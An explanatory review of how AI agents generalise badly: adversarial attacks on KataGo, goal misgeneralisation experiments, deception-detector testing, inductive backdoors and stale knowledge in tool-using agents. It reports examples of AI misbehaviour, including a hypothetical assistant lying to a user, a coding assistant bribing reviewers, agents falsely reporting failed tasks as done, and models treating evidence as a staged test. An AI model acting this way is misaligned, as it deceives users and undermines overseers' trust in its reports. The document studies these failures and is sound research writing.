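Retraining gave KataGo protection against attacks that the original network lacked. After the nine rounds, it lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against, if it searched enough. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train that version of KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 search visits per move but only 4% when it used 4,096.

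The retrained networks lacked a general grasp of the problem. The successful adversaries varied the size of the ring, its position and the stones inside it. Human players find these differences minor and can defend against all the versions in the same way. KataGo seems to have learned about each version more or less separately, so each correction left similar errors in place. One adversary also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. That attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

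The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how a 2026 version would fare. In July 2026, KataGo lost a prominent match to Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, who lost the first game and won the next two (권, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, 2026). But Shin had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, and five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The newspaper describes Shin's first win as a careful defence of that lead, with an opening that left KataGo little room to catch up. That is ordinary strong play with a handicap, so it is little evidence either way about the rings.

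### Unlucky changes and chosen ones

The taxi and Go experiments differ in too many ways to show how much worse an opponent is than bad luck. That comparison requires testing the same agent under both conditions, which Balogh and Jelasity (2026) did for chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained networks to continue records of chess games and counted the games in which the network made an illegal move. On ordinary test games, the networks with the most training data chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time.

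One of these networks had learned from 16 million human games. It played against an opponent that made random legal moves, and another that looked one move ahead and chose the legal move after which the network was most likely to reply with an illegal move. Some games began with ten moves from a training game, and others with random moves that led to unfamiliar positions.

| Opening | Random opponent | Opponent seeking illegal replies |
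|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | 10.7% | about 38.5% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

An unlucky opening made errors almost five times as common, even when nobody was trying to cause them. The hostile opponent had the largest relative effect where errors were otherwise rare. It made them 3.6 times as common after a familiar opening, but only 1.7 times as common after 60 random moves, when even random play produced an illegal move in half the games.

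Balogh and Jelasity also tried an opponent that always played the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability. After 60 random moves, this opponent caused an illegal reply in 37% of games, fewer than the random opponent did. Evidently, less likely moves are not necessarily harder for the network to handle. The least-likely detours in the taxi study follow the same rule, so they probably understate how often an opponent could cause errors by searching for them directly.

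How often a hidden error matters therefore depends on who, if anyone, is looking for it. Suppose a Go program misjudges a kind of position that comes up by chance in one game in 100,000, and loses whenever it does. A test of 1,000 ordinary games would miss the error 99% of the time, and the program's users would hardly suffer. But an opponent who can steer 97% of games into that position would win 970 games out of 1,000. The program's mistaken belief is the same in both cases, and so is the result when the position comes up, but the opponent makes that happen 97,000 times as often.

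Enthusiasts and professionals had used the Go program KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its ring weakness before they found it. The error must therefore have been rare in ordinary play, or at least hard to notice, even though the adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo. Three years without a known exploit didn't show how KataGo would fare against a determined opponent. Once someone has found such a weakness, others can use it too. An expert copied the adversary's method using only its game records, and the adversary itself won 6% of games against Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program, without training against it.

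Accidental changes give a more direct estimate of everyday risk, but only for the changes tested. The random-walk network's failures with 75% of turns blocked are weak evidence about normal use, because nobody drives through a city with that many closures. With 10% blocked, its performance didn't drop, so a shift doesn't always hurt an agent's performance. The shortest-path network is more worrying, because blocking just 1% of turns, as happens in ordinary driving, spoiled about 30% of rides.

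## Is the failure a wrong belief or a wrong goal?

CoinRun is a simple video game. The player's character starts at the far left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents handle levels they have never seen.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, then tested them on new levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The training signal was correct, since it rewarded only collecting the coin.

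An agent that ignores the coin will still pick up many coins that lie in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later repeat of the experiment, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. It didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

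Langosco and colleagues found that when they put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents ran past it much less often, and more variation helped further. Agents needed more variation in a second game, where they looked for cheese in a maze. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Agents trained with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large. This may be because cheese a few squares from the corner contradicts "go to the corner" much less than a coin in the middle of a level contradicts "go right".

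### Two descriptions of the same run

One can describe the CoinRun agent as wanting to reach the right end of the level and not caring about the coin, or as wanting the coin and believing that it is at the right end. That belief would be domain-bound, true in every training level and false in most test levels. Both descriptions fit what the agent did in training and in the test. The effect of training with the coin moved in 2% of levels doesn't show which is right either, because those levels could have corrected the belief or the goal.

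An agent that runs past a coin in plain view could still want the coin. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent trained on coins in one position might not recognise a coin elsewhere. If the network learned to detect "coin beside a wall", the agent could fail to see a coin that isn't beside one.

Researchers also tested whether the agent wanted to reach the wall at the end rather than to move right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent passed through all 114 times it reached the wall, which ruled out the wall as its goal. This behavior fits a goal of moving right, but it also fits a goal of getting the coin combined with a belief that the coin is further on.

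In the same experiment, the agent also made a false estimate that it did not act on. The training method uses two learned components, an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic was therefore wrong about where reward comes from. But the actor ran past the place that the critic rated highest, and the critic does not affect the moves once training is over, so examining the critic alone would not have shown what guided the agent.

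*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure that arises differently, from the agent's own success. The agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 when a monster hits it. It can also collect shields, and when a monster runs into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield are destroyed. The agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth having. In 200-step test episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, and this agent then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Another agent, trained on 100-step episodes, had experienced periods without monsters and did not make this mistake.

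Shah and colleagues say the first agent learned to value shields. But it could equally have valued only apples and believed more monsters were coming.

### Why watching the agent isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this ambiguity doesn't go away with more observation. They were concerned with working out what people want from what people do, but the mathematics applies to any policy. They split an agent into a reward function R, which represents its goal, and a planner p, which is everything that turns the goal into behaviour, including skill, biases and false beliefs. A pair fits the agent's policy π if

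p(R) = π

For any policy and any goal at all, some planner makes this equation true. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that produces π whatever the goal is. Three odd pairs always fit:

- The agent has no goal, and its planner produces π regardless.
- The agent's goal is to do exactly what it does, and it succeeds.
- The agent's goal is to avoid doing exactly what it does, and it always picks the worst action for that goal.

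Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably exclude such pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By that measure the odd pairs are among the simplest, because a few extra instructions turn a description of the policy into any of them. A sensible pair also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the agent has the opposite goal and plans against it. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen pair short.

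So an observer has to assume something about the agent that its behaviour can't establish. Assuming that the agent is roughly competent rules out the absurd pairs. But it doesn't rule out either description of the CoinRun agent, because in both, the agent acts sensibly on its beliefs.

Knowing the goal doesn't fully solve the problem either. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an agent whose goal the observer knows and whose beliefs about the effects of its own decisions are correct in the training domain. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and blood pressure also affects the result. In the training population, A leads to a good outcome for 40% of patients and B for 60%. People then use the system for patients whose second drug fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and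 colleagues construct two causal models that agree on every observation from training but disagree about these patients:

| | Good outcomes with A | Good outcomes with B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training population, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| Second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

An observer can't tell from the system's record which model it has learned, and so can't predict what it will choose for the new patients. In other cases the record rules out some choices. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when this happens, and the condition is easier to meet when the new situation was already common in training.

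### Supplying evidence against the belief

A practical way to tell a wrong belief from a wrong goal is to give the agent clear evidence that the suspected belief is false and see whether its action changes. In a hypothetical case from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's meetings with friends, which she always holds in restaurants. During the pandemic it proposes a restaurant again, and she asks for a video call. If its only error had been believing that she still preferred restaurants, it would now arrange the call. Instead, it keeps arguing for the restaurant and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. Its belief about her preference is now correct, so that belief can't explain why it keeps arguing.

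To judge whether a language model is misleading someone deliberately, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, recommend putting it in closely related situations, trying to change what it believes in each, and measuring how its actions change. They compare this to testing a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it may just have learned that whining opens doors. Researchers studying the 2026 incidents applied a similar test with edited transcripts.

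The test is most informative when the action changes. Suppose a coding agent is about to delete a folder that it describes as a practice copy. It then reads a file listing showing that the folder is the company's only copy, and it stops. If an equally long but irrelevant listing doesn't stop it, the belief that the folder was a practice copy probably guided the original plan. The evidence should be a fact about the folder, not a request to leave it alone, because an agent may obey a request without changing any belief.

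If the action doesn't change, more explanations are possible. Shah and colleagues' best example is an agent, built by someone else, that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time. During training, a partner that knew the order often went first, and the agent learned to follow the partner. Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that always went the wrong way. The agent lost points at each wrong sphere and could observe the losses directly, but it kept following the new partner and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

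They conclude that the agent had the goal of following its partner. That is reasonable, but it's also possible that the agent believed partners are always right. It had only met partners that were right in training, and it might never have learned to treat lost points as evidence that a partner is wrong. An agent can use evidence to correct a belief only if it has learned how that evidence bears on the belief.

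Smith and colleagues discuss several other ways in which such tests can mislead:

- **The behaviour may be a reflex.** Developers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. New evidence about Alice may change nothing, because the name triggers the answer without any belief about her or any goal that concerns her.
- **The model may treat the situation as fiction.** In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, played a secret service agent who lies to the president about a security breach. It added stage directions about its own posture and steady voice. Evidence inside a story may change what the character does without showing what the model believes about its real situation.
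- **The prompt may change the belief it was meant to test.** When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get it to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. They think the plain statement really changed what the model believed about itself, so its answer was mistaken and not a lie.

The second problem is common in tests that researchers write themselves. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts from a well-known honesty test looked like prompts from real use, and the larger, newer models mostly said no. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the person who wrote such a prompt probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher. A leading question can make a model more suspicious, so these answers don't establish that models notice the fiction unprompted. But an agent that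 carries on after reading alarming evidence may have concluded that the evidence is part of an exercise.

### Comparing actions with an internal map

Researchers can also try to read an agent's beliefs from its activations and check whether its mistakes make sense given those beliefs. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigating small grids with walls. The model received the whole grid as text before every move. A probe decoded which squares the model represented as walls, open space, its own position and the goal.

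On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the decoded grid. In those cases, the agent seems to have been heading for the goal but mistaken about the layout. The share ranged from 37% in the most maze-like grids to 88% in fairly open ones.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The probe identified only about 70 to 75% of squares correctly, and an inaccurate map will agree with some wrong moves by chance. If the decoded map guided the agent, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the real grid, but they fitted it slightly worse (82.5% against about 87%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model's representation of exact positions is uncertain, and that picking one best guess for each position loses this information. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves, though looser criteria are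 also easier to satisfy. Simple edits to the activations didn't reliably change the agent's moves, so the experiments haven't shown that it uses the map.

In the same study, the agent solved every grid in which it needed a key to open a door. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys lead to progress in games. Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in a maze game that rewards opening chests, each of which uses up one key. Agents trained where keys were scarce went on to collect every key when there were twice as many keys as chests. The domain-bound belief "keys are useful" would produce the goal "get keys", and training may never have required the network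 to distinguish the two.

### Confused agents and capable ones

A capability failure occurs when an agent acts incompetently in new situations, whatever its goal. Langosco and colleagues tested a formal way to distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation in a small grid. They compared how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some square with how probable it would be if it had no goal. When they moved the goal and the agent went to the goal's old position, the calculated probability that it was pursuing a goal was 99.99%, the same as for an agent that went to the right place. The figure was 7% for an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

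The method gives the same result whether the agent wants to reach the old square or wants to reach the goal and believes it is still on that square. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation doesn't separate these cases either. It requires that the agent could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little further training, and that its behaviour fits some other goal. It does not require that the network represent a goal. The label therefore describes behaviour, and it can apply to a capable agent with the right goal and one false belief.

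Both groups consider goal misgeneralisation the more dangerous failure, because a capable agent can use its skills to cause very bad outcomes. The sphere experiment supports this on a small scale. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. An agent that does nothing or acts at random usually scores 0 or 1 in that game, while the agent that skilfully followed the wrong partner lost many points.

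Confusion is harmless only where an agent can safely do nothing. A car that stops because it can't interpret the road causes little trouble in a car park but a great deal on a motorway. Pursuing the wrong goal skilfully can also do little harm. Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten examples in which it had to request the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When they then gave it 6 + 2 to evaluate, it output "What's 6?" before giving the right answer.

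A single false belief in an otherwise capable agent is more like goal misgeneralisation than general confusion. The agent that wrongly believes it can restore deleted files has an acceptable goal, and its competence enables it to delete the files. Langosco and colleagues write that capability failures risk only accidents due to incompetence. That may be true of a thoroughly confused agent, but a mostly competent one can cause severe accidents.

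A false belief and a wrong goal need different repairs. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain this with an agent that plans using two learned models. One predicts the result of each action, and the other predicts the reward in each state. Improving the first model should make capability failures rarer. But if the second is systematically wrong, improving the first can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently for the wrong outcome.

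For example, suppose an email assistant is meant to answer its owner's messages, but its reward model gives a high score to an empty inbox. The assistant decides to delete everything, which would cost the owner $1,000. If its world model is poor and its commands work only 10% of the time, the expected loss is $100. If a better world model makes its commands work 90% of the time, the expected loss rises to $900. The same improvement would make an assistant with the right goal nine times as useful.

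Shah and colleagues saw a similar effect in an agent that learned to chop down trees. At first it was too clumsy to do much damage. As its skill grew, it cut down almost every tree, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time because trees grow back very slowly when few are left. It eventually learned to leave enough standing. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, it destroyed them permanently. The parallel is loose because the agent became more skilled in general, rather than improving its world model specifically.

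A false belief can even keep a wrong goal harmless. In another story by Shah and colleagues, a programming assistant has learned the goal of getting people to accept its code, when the developers wanted it to write good code. The assistant works well as long as writing good code is the best way it knows to get acceptance. After learning more about the world, it finds that stealing money and bribing the reviewers works better. They say the story is implausible as written, but it offers a possible exception to the idea that correcting an agent's beliefs makes it safer. It is also one reason to find out which kind of error an agent has before repairing it. Some researchers also argue that reality tends to correct false beliefs but not wrong goals.

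### Predicting what an agent will pursue

Developers may know that several goals fit the training data without knowing which one an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict this from an agent's training history. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had a second training stage with a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, mostly pairs it had never had to choose between, and recorded which object it reached first. They used over 100 training histories and 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs for each agent and pair.

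The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, given that they had never had to compare such pairs in training. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give each object a single score per agent. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would usually reach. Shape mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage never rewarded.

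To predict the scores from the training history, they treat an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. If an object has value v, the agent reaches it, rather than reaching nothing, with probability

e^v / (1 + e^v)

Training on an object raises the values of its features until they add up to a fixed target. Suppose the target is 4, all values start at 0 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on red crosses gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. The developers then train the agent on black crosses, which already have a value of 2 because of their shape. This training splits the missing 2 points equally between the two features, so "black" rises to 1 and "cross" to 3.

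| Object | Value after training on red crosses | Value after further training on black crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 5 |
| Black cross | 2 | 4 |
| Red diamond | 2 | 2 |
| Black diamond | 0 | 1 |

In this simplified version, the agent would choose a red cross over a black one about 73% of the time, even though it trained on black crosses last. "Black" would end up with half the value it would have had if the agent had trained only on black crosses. Brown and Young also observed that old preferences persisted and new ones were weakened.

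Their full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others and for the network confusing some features. They fitted its 57 parameters to 298 agents, each with a network of 4.8 million parameters. The model predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives they tried. When they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the choices of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not yet capture the effects of order properly.

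The model predicts what an agent will do without determining whether the agent likes crosses or believes that they lead to reward. That may be enough for a developer who only needs to know where the agent will go, but it wouldn't be enough to predict how the agent would respond to evidence that crosses no longer lead to reward.

Brown and Young's agents all had the same design and trained in the same kind of maze, with one run for each training history. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built the failure into language models. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters in a multiple-choice test. "Alice" answered questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B. "Bob" did the reverse. The model learned to respond as each character about half the time.

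The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding each correct answer. The model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B, although the questions were the same. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The model could still answer the questions, since it was almost as accurate on label A as the original model had been before any of this training. Reinforcement learning had selected one of two existing policies by its results in the training domain, and the model followed that policy outside the domain too.

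They extended this to 20 characters, each of which answered questions with three of six labels. Training on three labels raised accuracy on those to about 60% and lowered it to zero on the other three. In another version, the labels were years. One character answered questions up to 2024, another up to 2025 and a third up to 2026. Training on questions from 2025 made the second character dominant, and further training on 2026 made the third dominant, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero throughout. The characters had been written so that none of them answered questions from 2027, so training could not select one that did. The result shows that a developer could keep retraining a model on recent tasks and still have it fail on the next ones. It doesn't show how often this happens to models that nobody has prepared in this way.

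A label triggered these models' refusals, much as a user's name can trigger a wrong answer, so evidence about the questions would probably not have helped. The failure is not a lack of ability, and it is not clearly a false belief. Calling it a goal adds little to saying that the model refuses when the label is present.

Researchers can therefore predict generalisation quite well when they know what an agent might have learned. Brown and Young knew that their objects differed only in colour and shape, and Barzdukas and colleagues had written the competing policies themselves. Nobody has a list of what a large language model might have learned from training on much of the internet and then on many kinds of task. Its developers can vary a training condition, as Langosco and colleagues varied the coin's position, but they first have to suspect that the condition matters.

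## What happens when an agent's knowledge is out of date?

A language model's training data end at a date called the training cutoff, but people use the model for months or years afterwards. For example, Enrique Lores became chief executive of PayPal on 1 March 2026. A model with an earlier cutoff may still believe that Alex Chriss has the job. The model did not change when that belief became false. The belief is domain-bound because it was true only until a particular date.

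A rule of cause and effect can go out of date too. The to-do app Todoist gives each task a priority from 1 to 4, and Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Experience Rot* that the highest priority is 1 in some of the app's software interfaces and 4 in others. If a service switched from the first convention to the second, an agent that still marked urgent tasks "1" would give them the lowest priority. A programmer would have changed this rule directly, whereas the rules in the Lucas critique change because people respond to a new policy.

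An agent can also be wrong about the present date, which affects how it reads all later evidence. Suppose one chief executive in ten leaves each year. An agent that thinks a month has passed since its cutoff estimates a less than 1% chance that a particular chief executive has left, so it sees little reason to check. If two years have passed, the chance is 19%. The agent may also take an old web page for a current one, or dismiss a new page that could correct its outdated facts as a misprint or a forgery. In one of the 2026 incidents, an agent took a 2026 date as a sign that its environment was staged.

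### Which year a model takes it to be

Models tend to place the present near their training cutoff, as van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). They asked models for the current year. They also gave models the words "In 1960 there", with many different years in place of 1960, and checked whether the next word was more likely to be a past verb such as "was" or a present or future one such as "is" or "will". They took the first year for which present and future verbs were more likely as the current year implied by the model's grammar. In 13 models that had only learned to predict text, the implied year differed from the cutoff by an average of 0.85 years.

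The researchers then tried to change the year the model treated as current by stating a new one in its instructions. They tested 351 target years from 1900 to 2250 on a small model that had been trained with such instructions. It named the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time and never implied a year outside 2019 to 2030. Some larger models from the Gemma and Qwen families did better on tense, though the best matched only 53.3% of the target years.

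Most of those target years are far from any date a real user would give, and a wrong verb tense is harmless. Van Adrichem and colleagues also didn't test whether the implied year affects decisions, such as whether to look something up. But their result means that an agent correctly stating the date is weak evidence that it uses that date in everything else it does.

### Nineteenth-century bird names

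Training a model on a few outdated facts can change its answers on unrelated subjects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples, repeated three times. Each example asked for a bird species and answered with a nineteenth-century name that is no longer used. The model then began answering other questions as if it were still the nineteenth century. It gave the number of US states as 38 and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

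A second dataset used the German names of cities that were once in Germany and are now in Poland or Czechia. After being trained on it, the model behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. The period the model adopted therefore depended on the names, so fine-tuning on any odd list probably wouldn't have had the same effect. Betley and colleagues also repeated selected experiments on several open models, so the effect isn't limited to GPT-4.1.

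They explain it by treating training as a rough form of Bayesian inference, in which a character for the model to play becomes more probable if it would have produced the training data:

P(character | data) ∝ P(data | character) × P(character)

Suppose a modern assistant would give an archaic bird name one time in ten, while a nineteenth-century speaker always would. After only ten archaic names, the data are ten billion times as likely under the nineteenth-century speaker. But a modern assistant that answers like a Victorian only when asked about birds would fit the data equally well, so the choice between these last two characters depends on how probable each was beforehand. GPT-4.1's training data included many texts by nineteenth-century speakers and, presumably, none by people who wrote like Victorians only when naming birds. If the nineteenth-century speaker started out 1,000 times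 as probable as the assistant that is Victorian only about birds, it stays 1,000 times as probable, however many bird names the model is trained on.

Betley and colleagues describe this as an explanation after the fact, and they offer no general theory for predicting such effects. These effects seem hard to predict. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine-learning researchers 64 datasets. The researchers correctly predicted a side effect of training in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. The datasets came from an automated search designed partly to find surprising side effects, so researchers might do better with ordinary datasets.

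The bird experiment is limited evidence about ordinary outdated knowledge. GPT-4.1 had already learned the modern names and the modern number of states, and fine-tuning changed which knowledge it used. A model that is merely two years past its cutoff has had no such fine-tuning. The dataset also contained nothing modern, whereas a company that fine-tunes a model on its old records would probably include recent ones too. The experiment does show that outdated beliefs need not be separate errors. Facts from the same period are linked in the model, so training on some of them can bring back others that were not in the data.

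### Loud and silent failures

When the software an agent uses changes, the agent's old method may fail with an error message or return a normal-looking result that is wrong. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both from real upgrades. Calling a function that no longer exists raises an error. But a priority level that used to print as "Priority.HIGH" may now print as "3", and a sum may be slightly more accurate than before and so no longer match the totals in a stored ledger.

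An error message usually stops the action and makes the problem easy to catch. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error from a tool as a problem in 91.3% of trials, compared with 58.8% when the tool returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials when the tool had worked, so some of the apparent detections may have been coincidental.

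Many failures that produce a visible error can be repaired. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, changed the descriptions, the required inputs and the list of available tools without changing how the tools worked. A simple program that checked each call against the current definitions and asked for one correction recovered 19 of 22 failures on one test and 33 of 45 on another. Such a check can detect a missing tool or an invalid input, but not a change in what a valid input means, such as when "1" now means the lowest priority.

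Testing can miss silent failures as well. Chen and colleagues built 73 tasks from changes in programming languages and databases that many businesses use, and listed possible repairs for the affected programs. Checks with typical inputs passed 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input chosen from the upgrade notes cut this to 6.5%. These figures cover the repairs that someone could make, not the ones that models prefer. When models wrote whole programs, GPT-5.6 Luna made few errors, but they were harder to catch than those of OpenAI's weaker gpt-oss-20b. Among wrong programs that ran cleanly, the typical checks passed 71% of Luna's and 52% of gpt-oss-20b's. The extra input lowered these figures to 48% and 11%.

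### When experience goes out of date

An agent can also acquire a belief during use and keep it after it becomes false. Xu, Yin and colleagues tested this with a calendar, a task list and a mail program, each in two versions that differed in one detail. The calendar's field for the people at a meeting, for example, was "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. An agent first completed a task in one version and then got a similar task in either the same version or the other. The calendar accepted a request in the old form without an error, ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting with nobody in it.

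The table shows the average success of six models on the second task. "Incomplete" documentation gave the range of a value, such as 1 to 4, but not what the value meant.

| Agent's experience | Incomplete documentation | Complete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier task | 63% | 88–100% |
| Earlier task in the same version | 100% | 100% |
| Earlier task in the other version | 23% | 26–49% |

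The agents often had access to the correct information. Even when the tool's current definition listed the new field or value, their first attempt used the old one 69% of the time. In one run, the model noticed that a field was missing from the definition and reasoned, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." Agents with experience checked the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. When the documentation was complete, the agent told the user that the task was done at the end of 347 of the 348 failed runs.

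More experience with the old version made this worse. The agents succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task in that version, 33% after three, and 26% after ten. Telling them that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling them to read the documentation raised success to 99% when the instruction was next to the request, but lowered it to 29% when the instruction was among the agent's general instructions.

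Relying on experience is reasonable if software seldom changes. With incomplete documentation, an agent with experience succeeds more often on average than one without as long as the chance of a change is below about 48%. At that point, its average success rate is 100% − 0.48 × 77 points, or 63%, the same as that of the agent without experience. But this calculation treats all failures alike. The agent without experience may also guess wrong and fail silently, but its user hasn't seen it succeed at ten tasks and so has less reason to stop checking its work.

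These were small services with a single change each, and the models were mostly fast, inexpensive ones. One of them, Qwen3.8-Flash, checked the stored result after every change it made and nearly always recovered. Models also differ in how they behave when a command stops working altogether. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.33 calls per task to commands that had become invalid, and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. A persistent memory roughly halved the figure for Gemini but raised it from 2.38 to 2.76 for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

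### Old code and old websites

A model can also keep using outdated knowledge from training when the prompt contains newer information. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to Python libraries, the shared code that programmers build on. All the changes came after the models' training had ended. When the prompt gave only a short description of a change, 25% of the models' programs didn't use the change, and fewer than half of the rest ran. With full documentation, 7% didn't use it, and 66% of the rest ran.

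Trust in old knowledge explains only part of this. Even with documentation and prompts to reason and check their work, the models ignored some changes completely, but just 16.4% of those failures used the old function. Many programs failed because the model invented a feature or got an input wrong. Also, 97 of the 270 changes were new functions, so a model couldn't have had outdated beliefs about them. The models' training data end in 2023 or earlier, so current models would probably do much better. The failures that Ashik and colleagues counted when running the code were also easy to notice, because the programs didn't run.

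Agents that use websites face changes in layout as well as in facts. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions with the same tasks and content. The first five versions use designs ranging from the early web to today, and the sixth has a plain, minimal design. They trained a small model, Qwen-3 4B, on recordings of successful runs and measured its success on every version.

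| Versions used in training | 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| 5 only | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on the oldest version raised the model's success by one point on that version but lowered it by nine points on version 5. For a weaker model, Llama-3.1 8B, the same training helped on both, raising success from 0.4% to 18.1% on the oldest version and from 0.8% to 7.1% on version 5. Training on five versions helped on the sixth, which was left out of training. These scores don't show whether the agents had false beliefs about where things were or lacked the skill to use an unfamiliar page, and a harmless failure to find an article counts the same as a wrong purchase.

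### Do search tools and a stated date solve the problem?

People often argue that an agent doesn't need current knowledge if it knows the date and can search the web, and search does help. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro answered only 20.5% of the questions about recent news in *LiveNewsBench* (2026). *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on facts that had changed since their training and stated the date in every prompt. Search raised their accuracy in checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points, and they answered 86 to 95% of direct questions correctly.

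Most of the remaining stale answers came from models that read only the extracts in the search results. Answers based only on these extracts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. In one case, the researchers told GPT-5.6 Luna that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It searched once, opened no pages and wrongly answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's site.

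Putting the right page in the prompt removed nearly all the errors in two models. On 50 claims about sport, Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 outdated ones when it had to find the page itself and none when the page was in its prompt. Even with the page, a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, accepted 8 of 49. To see why, Walters and colleagues tracked how strongly each layer of that model favoured a footballer's old and new clubs. When the model got the answer wrong, it favoured the new club at first and switched to the old one in the final layers. The prompt in that test also named the old club, so the model's memory was not the only source of the error.

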